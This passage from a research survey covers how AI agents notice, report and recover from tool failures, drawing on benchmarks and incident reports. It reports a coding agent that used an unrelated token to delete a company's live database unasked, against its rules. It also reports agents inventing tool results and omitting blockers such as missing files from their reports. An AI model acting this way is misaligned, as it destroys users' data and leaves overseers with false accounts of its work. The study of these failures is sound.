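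This distinction greatly reduced false alarms. Checks that tested every address and version number raised an alarm in 40% of cases where nothing relevant had changed. SkillGuard raised none in 599 such cases. With the best of five models, it found 76% of the known changes. In a trial on 49 real skills, without advance information about what had changed, 86% of its reports were correct by a conservative count.

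SkillGuard also helped models repair outdated skills. They succeeded in one attempt 78% of the time when they were told which assumption had broken, compared with 10% when they were told only that the skill was stale. The comparison is somewhat generous, because the detailed message included the new value when it was known, and for simple replacements a repair counted as successful if the new value appeared and the old one was gone. This check doesn't prove that the repaired skill works, but the results suggest that an alert should name the assumption that failed.

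### When the model itself is the failing service

Most harnesses also reach the model over the network, so it can fail like any other external service, returning an error, an empty reply or half an answer. *AgentChaos* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) is a tool that produces these faults by altering the model's replies before the agent's software reads them. It offers 65 combinations of fault type, target and timing.

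Tan and colleagues tested five agent systems with Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Seed-1.8. The table shows the drop in the percentage of tasks solved at the first attempt with Claude Sonnet 4.5. For the first four systems, it shows the range over six sets of programming, mathematics and general knowledge problems.

| System | How it works | Drop in success, in points |
|---|---|---|
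| MapCoder | A fixed sequence of planner, coder and debugger | 34 to 49 |
| MAD | One agent proposes and another criticises | 15 to 25 |
| AutoGen | One agent writes code and another runs it, in a loop | 7 to 21 |
| EvoMAC | Several agents revise their work in rounds | 14 to 18 |
| Mini-SE | A single coding agent works in a loop | 0.9, on SWE-bench Pro only |

The systems ranked in the same order with all four models, which suggests that their design explains the differences. In a fixed sequence, the coder must work with whatever the planner produces, and a single early fault lowered success by up to 84%. A loop gives the agent another chance to notice that something is missing. The very small drop for Mini-SE is harder to interpret because Mini-SE was tested on different, harder problems, and the success rate of a system that solves few problems to begin with can't fall far.

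Obvious failures did less harm than less obvious ones. Agents' software usually retries after an error code, but it often passes on an empty or shortened reply as if it were complete. Truncated replies did the most damage and were the hardest to trace afterwards. Existing diagnostic methods identified them correctly only 4.3% of the time. Garbled text reduced success by less than 7%, perhaps because the next model in line could detect the fault. The four models tested are older than the leading ones of late 2026, but a better model still can't recover the missing part of a truncated reply.

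Empty replies also occur without fault injection. Chen and colleagues found 12 cases in the bug reports they studied. In Gemini CLI, the model often returned nothing after the agent had loaded a large set of files. Until its developers added a workaround, the harness then dropped the user's latest prompt and carried on. CrewAI and LangChain usually crash when they receive an empty reply, which at least makes the failure visible.

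### PocketOS and the nine-second deletion

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted PocketOS's live database at the hosting company Railway, according to AI Incident Database's *Railway API*. PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. The deletion request worked as Railway had designed it, but it caused far more damage than a timeout usually does. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*, incorrectly says that Anthropic operates Cursor, which is another company's product. Anthropic only supplied the model.

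The fullest account is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by Crane, the founder of PocketOS. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for trying out changes, when it hit a credential mismatch. It tried to solve the problem by deleting a volume, the storage that holds a database's files, though nobody had asked it to delete anything.

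The agent needed an access token for this, so it searched the machine and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains through Railway's command-line tool, and did not know that it could also delete databases. Some retellings confuse this token, which made the deletion possible, with the credentials that caused the mismatch.

The agent then sent a single request, `volumeDelete`, with the volume's identifier. Railway's software checked the token, found it valid and deleted the volume without asking for confirmation. The whole process took nine seconds. The identifier was a string of letters and digits that didn't include a word such as "production", so nothing in the request would have shown the agent that it had the wrong target.

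When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked. Like the Replit agent's account, this explanation isn't strong evidence of what led to the command, though it does fit the request. Crane says both Cursor's built-in rules and the project's own rules prohibited destructive actions the user hadn't requested.

The volume's backups were deleted with it because Railway kept them in the same volume. Crane quotes Railway's documentation as saying that "wiping a volume deletes all backups". PocketOS restored its newest other copy, which was three months old, so when customers arrived to collect cars on Saturday morning, the rental companies had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the companies reconstruct reservations from payment records, calendars and emails. Some newer clients had no account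 in the restored database, although the payment system was still billing them.

When Crane published this account, more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not say whether it could recover the data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) quotes a message from Crane, dated 27 April, saying that Railway had recovered it. TechRadar's *'It took 9 seconds'* reports that Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, helped restore the data "within an hour". That hour must have started when Cooper stepped in, because Crane had already waited more than 30 hours.

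Railway's reply, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* by Abdelwahab, confirms the request and the token but differs on two points, the first being the backups. Abdelwahab says the deletion made them look unavailable in the dashboard, and Railway also keeps disaster backups at another site. He doesn't say which copy Railway used for the recovery. The claim that the agent destroyed the database and all its backups therefore describes what Crane could see at the time, but the data turned out to be recoverable.

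They also disagree about token access. Crane wrote that every Railway token had full control of an account. According to Abdelwahab, narrower tokens existed, including some limited to one project or environment, but Crane's had the broadest access possible, and Railway's set-up page had made that the easiest choice. Both are partly right. A token limited to staging could not have deleted the live volume, but none of the ordinary token types Abdelwahab lists is limited to one kind of operation, such as managing domains, the restriction Crane had assumed.

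The lack of a deletion delay mattered as much as the token. Railway's dashboard already gave users 48 hours to undo a deletion, but the older interface that the agent used deleted volumes immediately. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to that interface and now delays the deletion of backups too.

The agent first went wrong earlier, at the credential mismatch. This was a loud fault, and Woo and colleagues classify missing-permission errors as ones an agent can't fix by retrying or changing the call. The right response is to stop and tell the user, who in this case could have supplied the correct credentials.

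## Do agents notice that a tool result is wrong, and do they report it?

The PocketOS agent received an error message about its credentials and looked for a way around the problem instead of telling the user. With a quiet fault such as the stale order total, an agent gets no error message, so it has to notice the fault from the content of the result and then report it. Agents can fail at either step, by taking a wrong result for a correct one or by reporting a result although the tool failed or never ran.

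### How often agents notice

In *Tools Fail*, Sun, Min and colleagues (2024) generated 300 equations and gave models a wrong calculator answer to each. For (2 + 3) × 5, the calculator might return 21 (a changed digit), 205 (the wrong magnitude) or −25 (the wrong sign). People who can't multiply 120 by 131 in their heads still know that the answer ends in zero, and the experiment tested whether models use similar rough expectations. The models often accepted the wrong answers, but a short disclaimer in the prompt helped, according to Kraishan.

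An agent in the middle of a task has more to attend to than one equation. Kraishan therefore used 24 tasks with several steps each, set in simulated file systems, travel booking, share trading and similar services. Software caused one of four faults during a run:

- **Timeout:** the call returns a timeout error.
- **Missing tool:** an error reports that the tool is no longer available.
- **Renamed parameter:** the tool rejects the call because it doesn't recognise an argument.
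- **Corrupted value:** the call succeeds but returns altered content, such as a number that is off by 20% to 60%.

The first three faults are loud and the last is quiet. Kraishan tested six models in three pairs: Claude Haiku 4.5 with and without extended thinking, DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3, and the thinking and instruct versions of Qwen3. Of the 1,920 trials, 384 had no fault. Kraishan excluded 226 trials in which the planned fault never occurred, mostly because the agent didn't call the affected tool.

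Another model then judged whether the agent had treated the result as a problem. It was given one tool call, the result and what the agent wrote next, but not whether the run contained a fault.

| What the tool returned | Agent treated it as a problem | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| An error message | 91.3% | 88.3% to 94.1% |
| A plausible wrong value | 58.8% | 45.7% to 71.2% |
| A correct result | 26.8% | 17.8% to 36.5% |

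Scores for the three loud faults were within half a point of each other, although each fault calls for a different response. Agents therefore seem to react mainly to the presence of an error message.

The 58.8% for quiet faults is probably too high, because agents also reported problems with 26.8% of the correct results. If they would have objected to the same share of corrupted results for unrelated reasons, they noticed only about 44% of the quiet faults, calculated as (58.8 − 26.8) / (100 − 26.8).

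Kraishan was also the only person who checked the judge's labels. On the 92 trials that both labelled, their labels matched 85.9% of the time on whether the agent had treated the result as a problem. The labels matched much less often when they also separated agents that acknowledged an anomaly from agents that noticed it but explained it away, so Kraishan dropped that distinction.

Newer models also miss most quiet faults in online retail. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) built the tests in *RITE* from workflows and production records on a company's internal platforms. In one example, a user mostly watches local football, but one video mentions fan tokens that run on a blockchain. After an update, the profile tool lists the user's interest as "blockchain" instead of "local sports", and later steps recommend products on that basis.

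Zhang and colleagues gave each agent a half-finished task with a record of the earlier tool calls. At one point, the record contained either the correct value, a plausible wrong one or an obvious failure. Everything else was identical, so they could compare all ten models on the same 167 errors. The table shows five of them.

| Model | Noticed a wrong value | Noticed an obvious failure | Task success with a wrong value | Task success with an obvious failure |
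|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 33.6% | 57.9% | 40.3% | 50.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 28.0% | 59.4% | 36.3% | 52.6% |
| Kimi K3 | 26.3% | 59.0% | 30.2% | 55.5% |
| GLM-5.2 | 21.7% | 48.7% | 27.7% | 50.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 21.2% | 46.8% | 32.7% | 53.3% |

The ten models completed between 72% and 83% of tasks with the correct value, so a single wrong value cut success roughly in half. The rates of noticing are lower than Kraishan's partly because an agent had to identify the anomaly and act on it, whereas Kraishan counted a remark alone.

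Two other benchmarks gave similar results. In ToolMaze, Zhu and colleagues found that agents had the most trouble recovering from silent faults. In *ToolRobustBench*, Zheng, Wu and Chang (2026) tested seven models while disturbing, one at a time, the tool descriptions, the user's request, the tool's output and the runtime environment. The models did worst when the tool's output was disturbed.

### Errors that leave nothing to notice

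No agent could score 100% on quiet faults, because some don't conflict with anything the agent can see. In Kraishan's simulated vehicle, an agent can see that a fuel level above the tank's capacity is wrong. But if the same kind of corruption changed the total for three mugs from $48.60 to $60.00, nothing else in the refund task would contradict it.

Zhang and colleagues left outdated values out of their benchmark because an agent can't recognise an old value without a date or an earlier version to compare it with. They also required every wrong value to look reasonable, so some of the remaining errors may be nearly as hard to see. For example, to question the value "blockchain", an agent has to remember that the user mostly watches football. The agents noticed 34.2% of numbers shifted into a neighbouring range, but only 9.9% of categories that were too broad or too narrow.

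However, the agents in RITE could check a result even if it didn't look odd. The tools themselves worked, so an agent could repeat the original call and obtain sound evidence. Agents did this in only 147 runs, out of at most 1,670 with a wrong value.

More suspicion isn't always better, because a tool's answer can look wrong and be right. Soni (2026), in *ToolFailBench*, tested the opposite mistake with 1,000 questions in finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate. For 750 of them, the model needed a tool, and the tool returned a value that conflicted with what the model probably remembered, such as an unfamiliar share price. The model was supposed to use the returned value. The other 250 questions needed no tool. Soni distinguishes four failures:

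- **Tool-Skip:** the model never runs a tool it needs.
- **Result-Ignore:** the model runs the tool but doesn't use the returned data.
- **Output-Fabrication:** the model runs the tool but adds invented details to its answer.
- **Unnecessary-Tool-Use:** the model calls a tool for a question it should answer directly.

| Model | Correct tool use | Tool-Skip | Result-Ignore | Output-Fabrication | Unnecessary-Tool-Use |
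|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 86.3% | 11.8% | 1.7% | 0.1% | 0.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79.3% | 15.6% | 4.4% | 0.7% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 79.1% | 14.2% | 5.5% | 1.2% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 62.6% | 24.2% | 11.2% | 2.0% | 77.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47.3% | 20.6% | 30.4% | 1.6% | 98.4% |

Grok 4.3 scored highest among the 19 models in the main comparison, though its lead over the next two was within the margin of error. Most models failed mainly by not using the tool, and they rarely overrode a result once they had it.

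A model that copied every tool result would never commit Result-Ignore, but it would also repeat every wrong answer from the broken calculator. A low rate of ignored results therefore doesn't show that a model will handle faulty tools well, since the model may just defer to its tools. Each of Soni's tasks is also a single question, so they don't test whether an agent notices a conflict between two results in a longer task.

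### More reasoning and reminders to check

Kraishan compared models that reason at length before acting with models that don't, using 450 matched pairs of runs. Both models in a pair came from the same family and faced the same task and fault. The reasoning models treated the faulty result as a problem 9.3 points less often, but they were 10.4 points more likely to change their next action. The two groups recovered about equally often.

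| Model family | Noticed, reasoning model | Noticed, standard model |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 82.0% | 88.2% |
| DeepSeek | 78.6% | 82.5% |
| Qwen3 | 67.5% | 84.0% |

Only the Qwen3 difference is well supported. The Claude difference disappears under another reasonable statistical model, and the DeepSeek difference could be due to chance. DeepSeek-R1 also sometimes wrote tool calls as ordinary text, which the harness could not run.

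The way Kraishan measured noticing may explain part of the gap. The measure relied on what an agent wrote after the result, so an agent that spotted an error and worked around it without comment counts as having missed it. If reasoning models do this more often, they would appear to notice less and change course more, which is the pattern in the data. Three pairs of models are too few to tell whether this explanation is right.

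Kraishan also added one line to the prompt for the two Claude models, asking them to check briefly after every call whether the result was what they expected. It made no measurable difference. Detection of quiet faults went from 60.6% to 59.6%. The disclaimer in *Tools Fail* may have worked better because those models had only one result to judge, while Kraishan's agents also had a plan to carry out.

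Zhang and colleagues tested a more demanding check. They told three models to treat every tool result as possibly unreliable, and added a separate step in which the model considered whether to verify the result before using it. All three noticed more errors and repeated more calls, and GLM-5.2 went back to the source more than three times as often. Task success rose only modestly, and not at all for Claude Opus 4.8.

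This is partly because, in 57.8% of the runs where an agent noticed the problem, the latest value it had from the source was still wrong. Agents that noticed the error completed 65.5% of tasks when they repeated the source call and 38.7% when they didn't. Some agents corrected the error but didn't keep the correction. One reconstructed the correct timestamps and used them in its next call, then redefined the period in question and chose the wrong comment.

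In Kraishan's data, quiet faults barely changed how the tasks ended. After a corrupted value, 60.4% of runs left the simulated services in the same state as a fault-free run. Two fault-free runs matched each other only 63.3% of the time, so the difference is within ordinary variation. Of the four faults, only a missing tool clearly lowered the match rate, to 39.9%.

But this outcome depends only on changes to the services, not on what the agent tells the user. If a customer asks what three mugs cost and the agent answers $60.00 instead of $48.60, the run still counts as a success because the shop's records stay correct.

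### Reporting a result the tool never returned

An agent can also report a figure that no tool supplied. Suppose the shop's agent writes a call to look up order A-1047 and then, in the same reply, writes "Final answer: your refund is $15.00". If the harness accepts the final answer and ends the task, the lookup never runs and the $15.00 has no source. The customer still gets the same kind of message as after a real lookup.

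Gurram traced most invented results to this design. Across nine proprietary models, 469 runs ended without an executed tool call. In 462 of them, the model wrote a call and a final answer in the same reply. A model judge classified 272 of the 469 answers as invented.

The rate of invented results varied widely between models. Under a cautious rule that misses about a third of the cases the judge flagged, GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B invented no results, while Gemini-2.0-Flash did so in 38.5% of runs and Hermes-3-Llama-3.1-8B in 42.5%. These figures reflect both the model and the harness. Qwen2.5-14B, for example, called tools in 61% of runs with this harness but in 93.5% with its built-in tool-call format.

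Developers can remove much of the problem without changing the model by using the built-in format, stopping the model as soon as it completes a call, or having the harness reject any final answer that follows a call it hasn't run. Gurram compared real and simulated tools in a small trial with four OpenAI models. The models invented results in 11.6% of tasks with real tools and 13.8% with simulated ones, so the simulation doesn't seem to be why they invent results.

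Soni saw similar answers from two small models, glm-4-9b and mistral-7b. Neither completed a valid tool call on the questions that needed one, yet several of their answers cited a tool as the source of plausible figures. The software that reads the calls may be partly why mistral-7b completed none. A reader can't detect such an answer from its wording, but the harness can detect it by checking which tools ran.

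*Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) tested what a model does when a tool runs but returns nothing useful. The model was forced to call the tool, and every result was unusable, however often it retried. The questions asked for exact values from fictional company systems, such as an account balance, so the model couldn't know the answer. A reply counted as dishonest if it presented a value without a warning, or if it declined and gave a false reason, such as claiming that it had no access to accounts.

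Gemini 2.5 Flash did this in 14.1% of 688 cases when its prompt told it to base answers on the tool's result. The rate depended almost entirely on whether the tool reported an error.

| What the tool returned | Dishonest replies |
|---|---|
| An error status, for a timeout or server error | 0% |
| A success status with a cut-off response | 3.5% |
| A success status with no data | 8.1% |
| A success status without the needed field | 14.0% |
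| A success status with outdated or unavailable data | 18.6% |
| A success status with unreadable characters | 23.3% |
| A success status with "[REDACTED]" as the value | 45.3% |

This repeats Kraishan's contrast in a more extreme form, because most of these results were visibly useless and the model still sometimes answered. However, the 45.3% reported by Sethi and colleagues also includes replies that merely passed on the useless text. A customer who reads that the balance is "[REDACTED]" is unlikely to be misled, but that reply counts the same as an invented balance of $4,182.30, which is far worse.

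The agent's default instructions also mattered. The rate was 24.7% with the CrewAI framework's standard prompt, in a slightly different set-up. Sethi and colleagues examined the prompts of nine frameworks and found no instructions for handling tool failures in any of them.

They then added an instruction to begin each answer with a status line, either `retrieval_status: OK` or `retrieval_status: FAILED`, and listed the kinds of result that count as failed. Dishonest replies fell from 14.1% to 0.9%. The instruction improved 92 replies and made one worse. Telling the model to verify the result, without giving it a way to declare failure, lowered the rate only to 6.5%. The harness can also check the status line for `FAILED` and stop.

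Every tool call in this benchmark failed, so the experiment can't show how often the instruction would make a model reject a good result. It also doesn't cover plausible errors, such as a stale total of $54.00, which would give an agent no reason to write FAILED.

### Leaving out what went wrong

An agent can mislead people by leaving facts out of a true report. Suppose the shop's agent has to update prices from a supplier's new list, can't find the file and uses last month's list instead. If it reports only that it has updated the prices, the shop's staff have no reason to look for the missing file.

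The strongest current models still have this problem. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, from November 2026, reports that the two new models took fewer improper actions than the earlier GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks and scored about the same on most alignment tests. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI added reporting instructions to Codex, its coding agent, that substantially reduce these omissions. The status line instruction also changed what models disclosed.

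OpenAI classifies the behaviour as a form of deception. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section called "Blocker Deception", and the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists a test with a broken search tool among its checks for deceiving users. The omissions matter because a fault that produces an error message is supposed to be the easy case. The agent has read the message, but the user learns of it only if the agent reports it or someone reads the full trajectory.

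### What people found by reading the output

A quiet failure in daily use can last for weeks, whereas experiments end after a few minutes. Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, followed one personal-assistant system that runs about 40 scheduled jobs and sends results to its owner through messaging apps. Over eight weeks in spring 2026, Wu documented 22 incidents in which something had failed while every automatic indicator looked normal. The failures stayed hidden for 13 hours to 60 days. Wu estimates that finding them took 10 to 100 times as long as fixing them.

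In four incidents, an error ended up as believable content. One began with a single malformed character in text the system had collected from the web:

1. The character interrupted the writing of a request, so the adapter, the part of the system that passes requests on to model providers, received half a request and returned an HTTP 400 error.
2. A logging function printed the error to standard output, the channel from which the next program collected its data.
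3. The system stored the error messages as if they were notes on current events.
4. A model that had to look for patterns in those notes wrote an analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis", which had never happened.
5. The owner received the analysis as part of a routine digest.

Sending the log to standard error would have stopped the error from spreading this way. The model had no failed call of its own to report, and by the time it read the text, other software had made an obvious error easy to miss.

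People found about 70% of the failures by reading what the system sent them. They noticed, for instance, that a digest looked shallow or hadn't arrived. The system's 4,286 unit tests and 827 other checks kept passing through most of the incidents. For months, 67 of the checks had been running empty code and passing every time. In the 60-day case, a backup was failing because the operating system denied it access. The diagnostic commands lacked the same permission and returned nothing, which the system recorded as normal.

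Wu now spends half an hour a week reading the output as a user would. A model also reviews the previous day's messages. The model has found real faults, including an invented claim, but it once wrongly reported that a message was cut off, because it had seen only a sample of the text.

A single system can show that such failures occur and how they get past particular safeguards. The chain from a bad character to a false news item is useful to anyone building a similar pipeline, even if it is rare. The percentages are much less likely to apply to other systems. Wu selected incidents that the automatic checks had missed, so those checks were bound to score low, and an owner who reads less carefully would find fewer incidents. Wu and Claude, which helped build the system and write the incident reports, classified the incidents themselves, without independent reviewers. Many of the 22 were ordinary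 software faults, such as a job that nobody had added to the schedule. Because the study included only incidents that someone had found, it omits any failures still hidden when it ended, and the longest delays may therefore exceed 60 days.

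## Do agents recover from tool failures, and do stronger models recover better?

An agent that notices a fault can repeat the call, get the same result another way, or stop and report which step failed. *Recovery* means reaching a correct outcome in one of these ways. The correct outcome can be to leave the task unfinished, for example by not issuing a refund when no working tool can supply the order total.

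Experimenters can measure recovery only if they know which ways of completing the task were still available after a tool failed. Otherwise, an agent may seem robust because the fault happened to clear before its second attempt, or weak because it gave up on a task that nobody could have finished.

### A benchmark with known ways out

ToolMaze, which Zhu and colleagues released in June 2026, deals with this by building the solution before the question. They wrote 270 simulated tools and had a language model link several of them into a graph, in which each node is a tool call and each arrow carries one call's result to another. They then listed every valid path through the graph. A model wrote the user's request only after that, and they kept the request only if another model could work out the same graph from it.

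The 400 tasks come in four levels of 100 each. In terms of the refund example, the levels look like this:

- **One route:** only `get_order` can supply the total, so a permanent fault there ends the task.
- **A substitute tool:** a second lookup tool returns the same total.
- **A substitute sequence:** the agent can instead find the customer's account and then list its payments.
- **Several such choices:** the task takes 11 calls on average and has six valid routes.

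Each model attempts every task once without a fault and once with each of the four faults (loud or quiet, transient or permanent). In tasks with equivalent tools, the first one the agent calls fails and the others keep working, so an agent can't avoid the fault by a lucky choice.

Zhu and colleagues use three measures. The success rate is the share of runs with a correct outcome, which includes stopping when no route is left. The recovery rate is the share of runs, among those in which the agent met the fault, where it retried, switched or stopped as it should have, even if something else went wrong later. The recovery cost measures wasted calls. If the shortest way to finish after the fault takes three calls and the agent makes six, the recovery cost is 1 − 3/6 = 0.5. A failed run scores 1 however few calls the agent made, so a high average can reflect failures more than wasted calls.

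Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 77% of tasks when every tool worked, the best result of nine models. With quiet transient faults, where repeating the call would have returned the right data, it completed under 6%. The table shows success rates for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with and without a warning in the prompt that tools may fail.

| Fault | Sonnet 4.6, no warning | Sonnet 4.6, warning | Gemini 3.1 Pro, no warning | Gemini 3.1 Pro, warning |
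|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loud, transient | 49.0% | 75.5% | 59.8% | 65.3% |
| Loud, permanent | 27.0% | 39.5% | 30.0% | 42.5% |
| Quiet, transient | 5.8% | 27.8% | 6.8% | 43.3% |
| Quiet, permanent | 6.0% | 25.3% | 9.0% | 34.0% |
| Average of the four | 21.9% | 42.0% | 26.4% | 46.3% |

Without faults, Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 71.3% of tasks and GPT-5.5 completed 70.0%. Across the four faults, GPT-5.5 averaged 31.2% without the warning and 43.6% with it. All three models are older than the leading models of late 2026.

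Zhu and colleagues instructed the model that generated the quiet faults to make each one detectable by common sense, so subtle errors can't explain the low figures for these faults. For example, a tool might return −50°C for a city, Tokyo's weather when asked about Beijing, or a completed payment with no transaction number.

The result for loud transient faults is in some ways more surprising. An error such as "Too Many Requests" only requires the agent to wait and try again, yet Sonnet 4.6 lost 28 points when it got one without a warning. With the warning it lost almost nothing, so it was evidently able to retry but often didn't without the warning.

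### What the warning changed

In the warning, Zhu and colleagues told the agent to consider whether each result was coherent and usable for the next step. They also told it that other combinations of tools might do the same job, and that it should stop and name the failed step if nothing worked. All nine models scored better overall with the warning.

By contrast, Kraishan's reminder to check every result made no measurable difference. One likely reason is that Kraishan's corrupted numbers were less extreme. A price that is 40% too high can look plausible when a temperature of −50°C would not. Kraishan's prompt also asked the agent only to check, whereas ToolMaze's warning explained what to do after finding a problem. Finally, Kraishan measured whether agents noticed the fault, while ToolMaze measured whether the task ended correctly.

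A warning that advises an agent to stop can also make it stop too early. With the warning, GPT-5.5 responded correctly to 86% of permanent loud faults in tasks with only one route, where it should stop. But in tasks where it should have replaced one sequence of tools with another, it recovered from only 5% of these faults, down from 11% without the warning. Sonnet 4.6's recovery rate in those tasks rose from 23% to 35% with the same warning.

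Zhu and colleagues used the warning only in runs with a fault, not in the fault-free ones, so their results don't show how often a warned agent would reject a sound result or abandon a task it could have finished. Developers should measure this before adding such a warning, because most tool calls in ordinary use succeed.

### When the usual route is blocked

In a large system, an agent may have to search for the alternative route as well as choose it. *PlanBench-XL* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 327 retail tasks and 1,665 tools. The agent can't see the full list of tools, so it describes what it needs and a search returns up to 30 candidates at a time. The shortest solutions take five to nine calls.

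Liu and colleagues blocked a route by replacing a tool on it with a faulty one. The replacement returned an error message, returned a wrong value (such as "tuna" as the status of a refund), or did a related but different job. They always left at least one complete route open and told the agent in the prompt that every task had a solution.

GPT-5.4 completed 51.9% of tasks when no tools were blocked, about 30% when only one route was left, and 11.4% when that route was the longest one. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest with no tools blocked, at 77.1%. When Liu and colleagues blocked the same tools but changed how they failed, wrong values did more harm than error messages or misleading tools in every model they compared.

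The records of individual calls show why. After a replacement tool returned a wrong value, agents passed that value to a later call in 42.2% of cases, and GPT-5.4 did so in 55.9%. They never passed an error message to a later call. But after a visible error, agents sometimes continued with the same approach, looking for tools that would use the result the failed tool should have supplied.

When Liu and colleagues examined unproductive calls in failed runs with blocks in place, they found that in 71.1% of cases the agent had already come across a tool that would have moved the task forward. Agents tended to pick tools they had found recently and to overlook useful ones from earlier searches. Liu and colleagues also told agents to keep exploring, up to five times, when they were about to finish with a wrong answer, but most models gained less than 5 points. These prompts depended on knowing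 that the answer was wrong, which an ordinary harness doesn't have as information.

The models also tended to fail in different ways. With blocks in place, GPT-5.4 ended 80.6% of its failed runs by saying that it couldn't determine the answer. DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave a wrong value in 65.9% of its failures, and Gemini 3.5 Flash kept searching without result in 85.1%. These failures count equally in an accuracy score, but they have different consequences for a shop. If the agent gives up, an employee can take over. If it keeps searching, the shop pays for useless calls. If it reports a wrong amount, the next step may pay that amount out.

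### Does recovery improve with model size?

Zhu and colleagues also compared six open-weight models of different sizes. In their fitted trends, success without faults rose by 17.85 points for every tenfold increase in the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), while recovery rate rose by only 4.88. They concluded that fault tolerance is a separate ability that scaling doesn't address.

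Six models are too few to support such a precise ratio, especially since they come from four developers and differ in more than size. Comparing two models from the same family removes some of those differences. Qwen3.5-397B has more than eleven times as many parameters as Qwen3.5-35B but performed about the same. The larger model completed 42.0% of tasks when there were no faults, compared with 41.5% for the smaller one, and both recovered from about 29.5% of faults without the warning. The steep rise in ordinary success with model size seems to come mainly from GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which are large but also come from different developers and were trained differently.

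Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026) also compared two models from one family, OpenAI's open models gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B, in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*. They built MCP-Injector, software that sits between an agent and its MCP tools and alters or withholds results. To make the mix of faults realistic, they used GPT-4o to classify 57,240 discussion threads from 1,774 public MCP projects and injected faults in the proportions they found. About 71% of the injected faults were error messages, 19% were wrong or malformed content, and 10% were delays or missing replies. Because bug reports are mostly about problems that persist, 91% of the faults were permanent.

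The experiment ran 25 tasks with the two models, three agent frameworks and three conditions, and repeated each combination three times. Of the 1,350 runs, 450 had faults. GPT-4o mini scored the results, and the average task-completion score fell from 8.08 out of 10 to 3.23 with faults. Agents still finished between 88% and 97% of the runs, so most of the drop came from poorer answers rather than crashes or timeouts.

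The larger model showed no advantage in resilience. Iannillo and colleagues divided each run's score with faults by its score without them, and the two models' ratios differed by only 0.009. But the 95% interval for the difference ran from −0.39 to 0.37, wide enough to include a substantial advantage for either model. The many permanent faults also limit what the comparison can show. If the only tool for a step fails permanently, a larger model can't get the data either, and the design didn't guarantee another way to get it.

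The scoring also adds some noise. In one run with a unit conversion tool, the larger model worked out every conversion from memory and scored 9.3 for task completion. That may be harmless for unit conversion, but it isn't recovery, and doing the same with a customer's order total would be dangerous. The framework may have mattered more than the model. Agents built with LangChain lost somewhat less than the others, though Iannillo and colleagues call this evidence suggestive.

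A third comparison is more favorable to larger models. *BENCH2ROBUST* (Chen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) added faults to existing benchmarks, mainly of customer service. Each tool call had a 40% chance of failing, with at most five of these faults per task. Success fell in 69 of the 70 combinations of seven models and ten task groups. The table shows results for the four Qwen3 models on 473 retail tasks and on 200 tasks from BFCL, a benchmark that tests tool calls over several turns.

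| Model | Retail, no faults | Retail, faults | BFCL, no faults | BFCL, faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (thinking version) | 71.9% | 25.2% | 31.5% | 13.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 67.0% | 41.9% | 26.0% | 14.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 70.2% | 49.1% | 39.5% | 19.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 72.7% | 58.8% | 59.5% | 26.0% |

In the retail columns, the four models did about equally well without faults, but with faults the smallest kept 35% of its success rate and the largest 81%. The larger models therefore handled the faults better even though they were hardly better at the task. This pattern disappears on BFCL, where the largest model did best in absolute terms but kept only 44% of its fault-free success rate, about the same as the smallest. Chen and colleagues don't present these results as a scaling law because the models differ in version as well as size.

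In these comparisons, larger models sometimes recover much better than smaller ones and sometimes no better, and the task seems to matter a great deal. The results don't support a general rule about size and recovery, so the ratio of 3.66 shouldn't guide the choice of model.

Size is also only a rough guide to a model's capability, and capability with working tools doesn't predict recovery well either. In ToolMaze, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's task completion rate was 7 percentage points lower than Sonnet 4.6's when all tools worked, but 9 points higher (31.1% against 21.9%) when tools failed without warning.

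The closest evidence for newer models is Li's experiment on duplicate payments and other writes. When a lookup could show whether a write had completed, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 almost never repeated a completed one, while the much older GPT-4.1 usually did. This is a large improvement in recovery from loud faults, so the low ToolMaze scores for these faults probably understate how well the newest models recover. Li's experiment provides no evidence of a similar improvement with quiet faults.

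### The same error in a different place

A model's response to an error also depends on how the harness presents it. Woo and colleagues tested whether moving the error message out of the tool result changes the model's next action. They used 13 open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters and three kinds of error, each with a clear correct response. The model should repeat the call after a temporary failure, change the argument named in the error message after a correctable mistake, and stop and tell the user when access is denied.

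In the main experiment, they varied the position of the error and the guidance given to the model. The error either stayed in the tool result or was moved into a note in the user's message, with the failed call removed from the history. One example of the guidance was "This is a temporary failure. Retrying the same call is expected to succeed."

With the error in its usual place and no guidance, five of the six main models retried a call after a temporary failure at most 37% of the time, and one never did. Moving the error into a note made these five respond correctly to temporary and correctable errors almost every time. Adding guidance to the tool result also helped five of the six. The models' weights did not change, so low scores on explicit errors partly reflect how the harness presents them.

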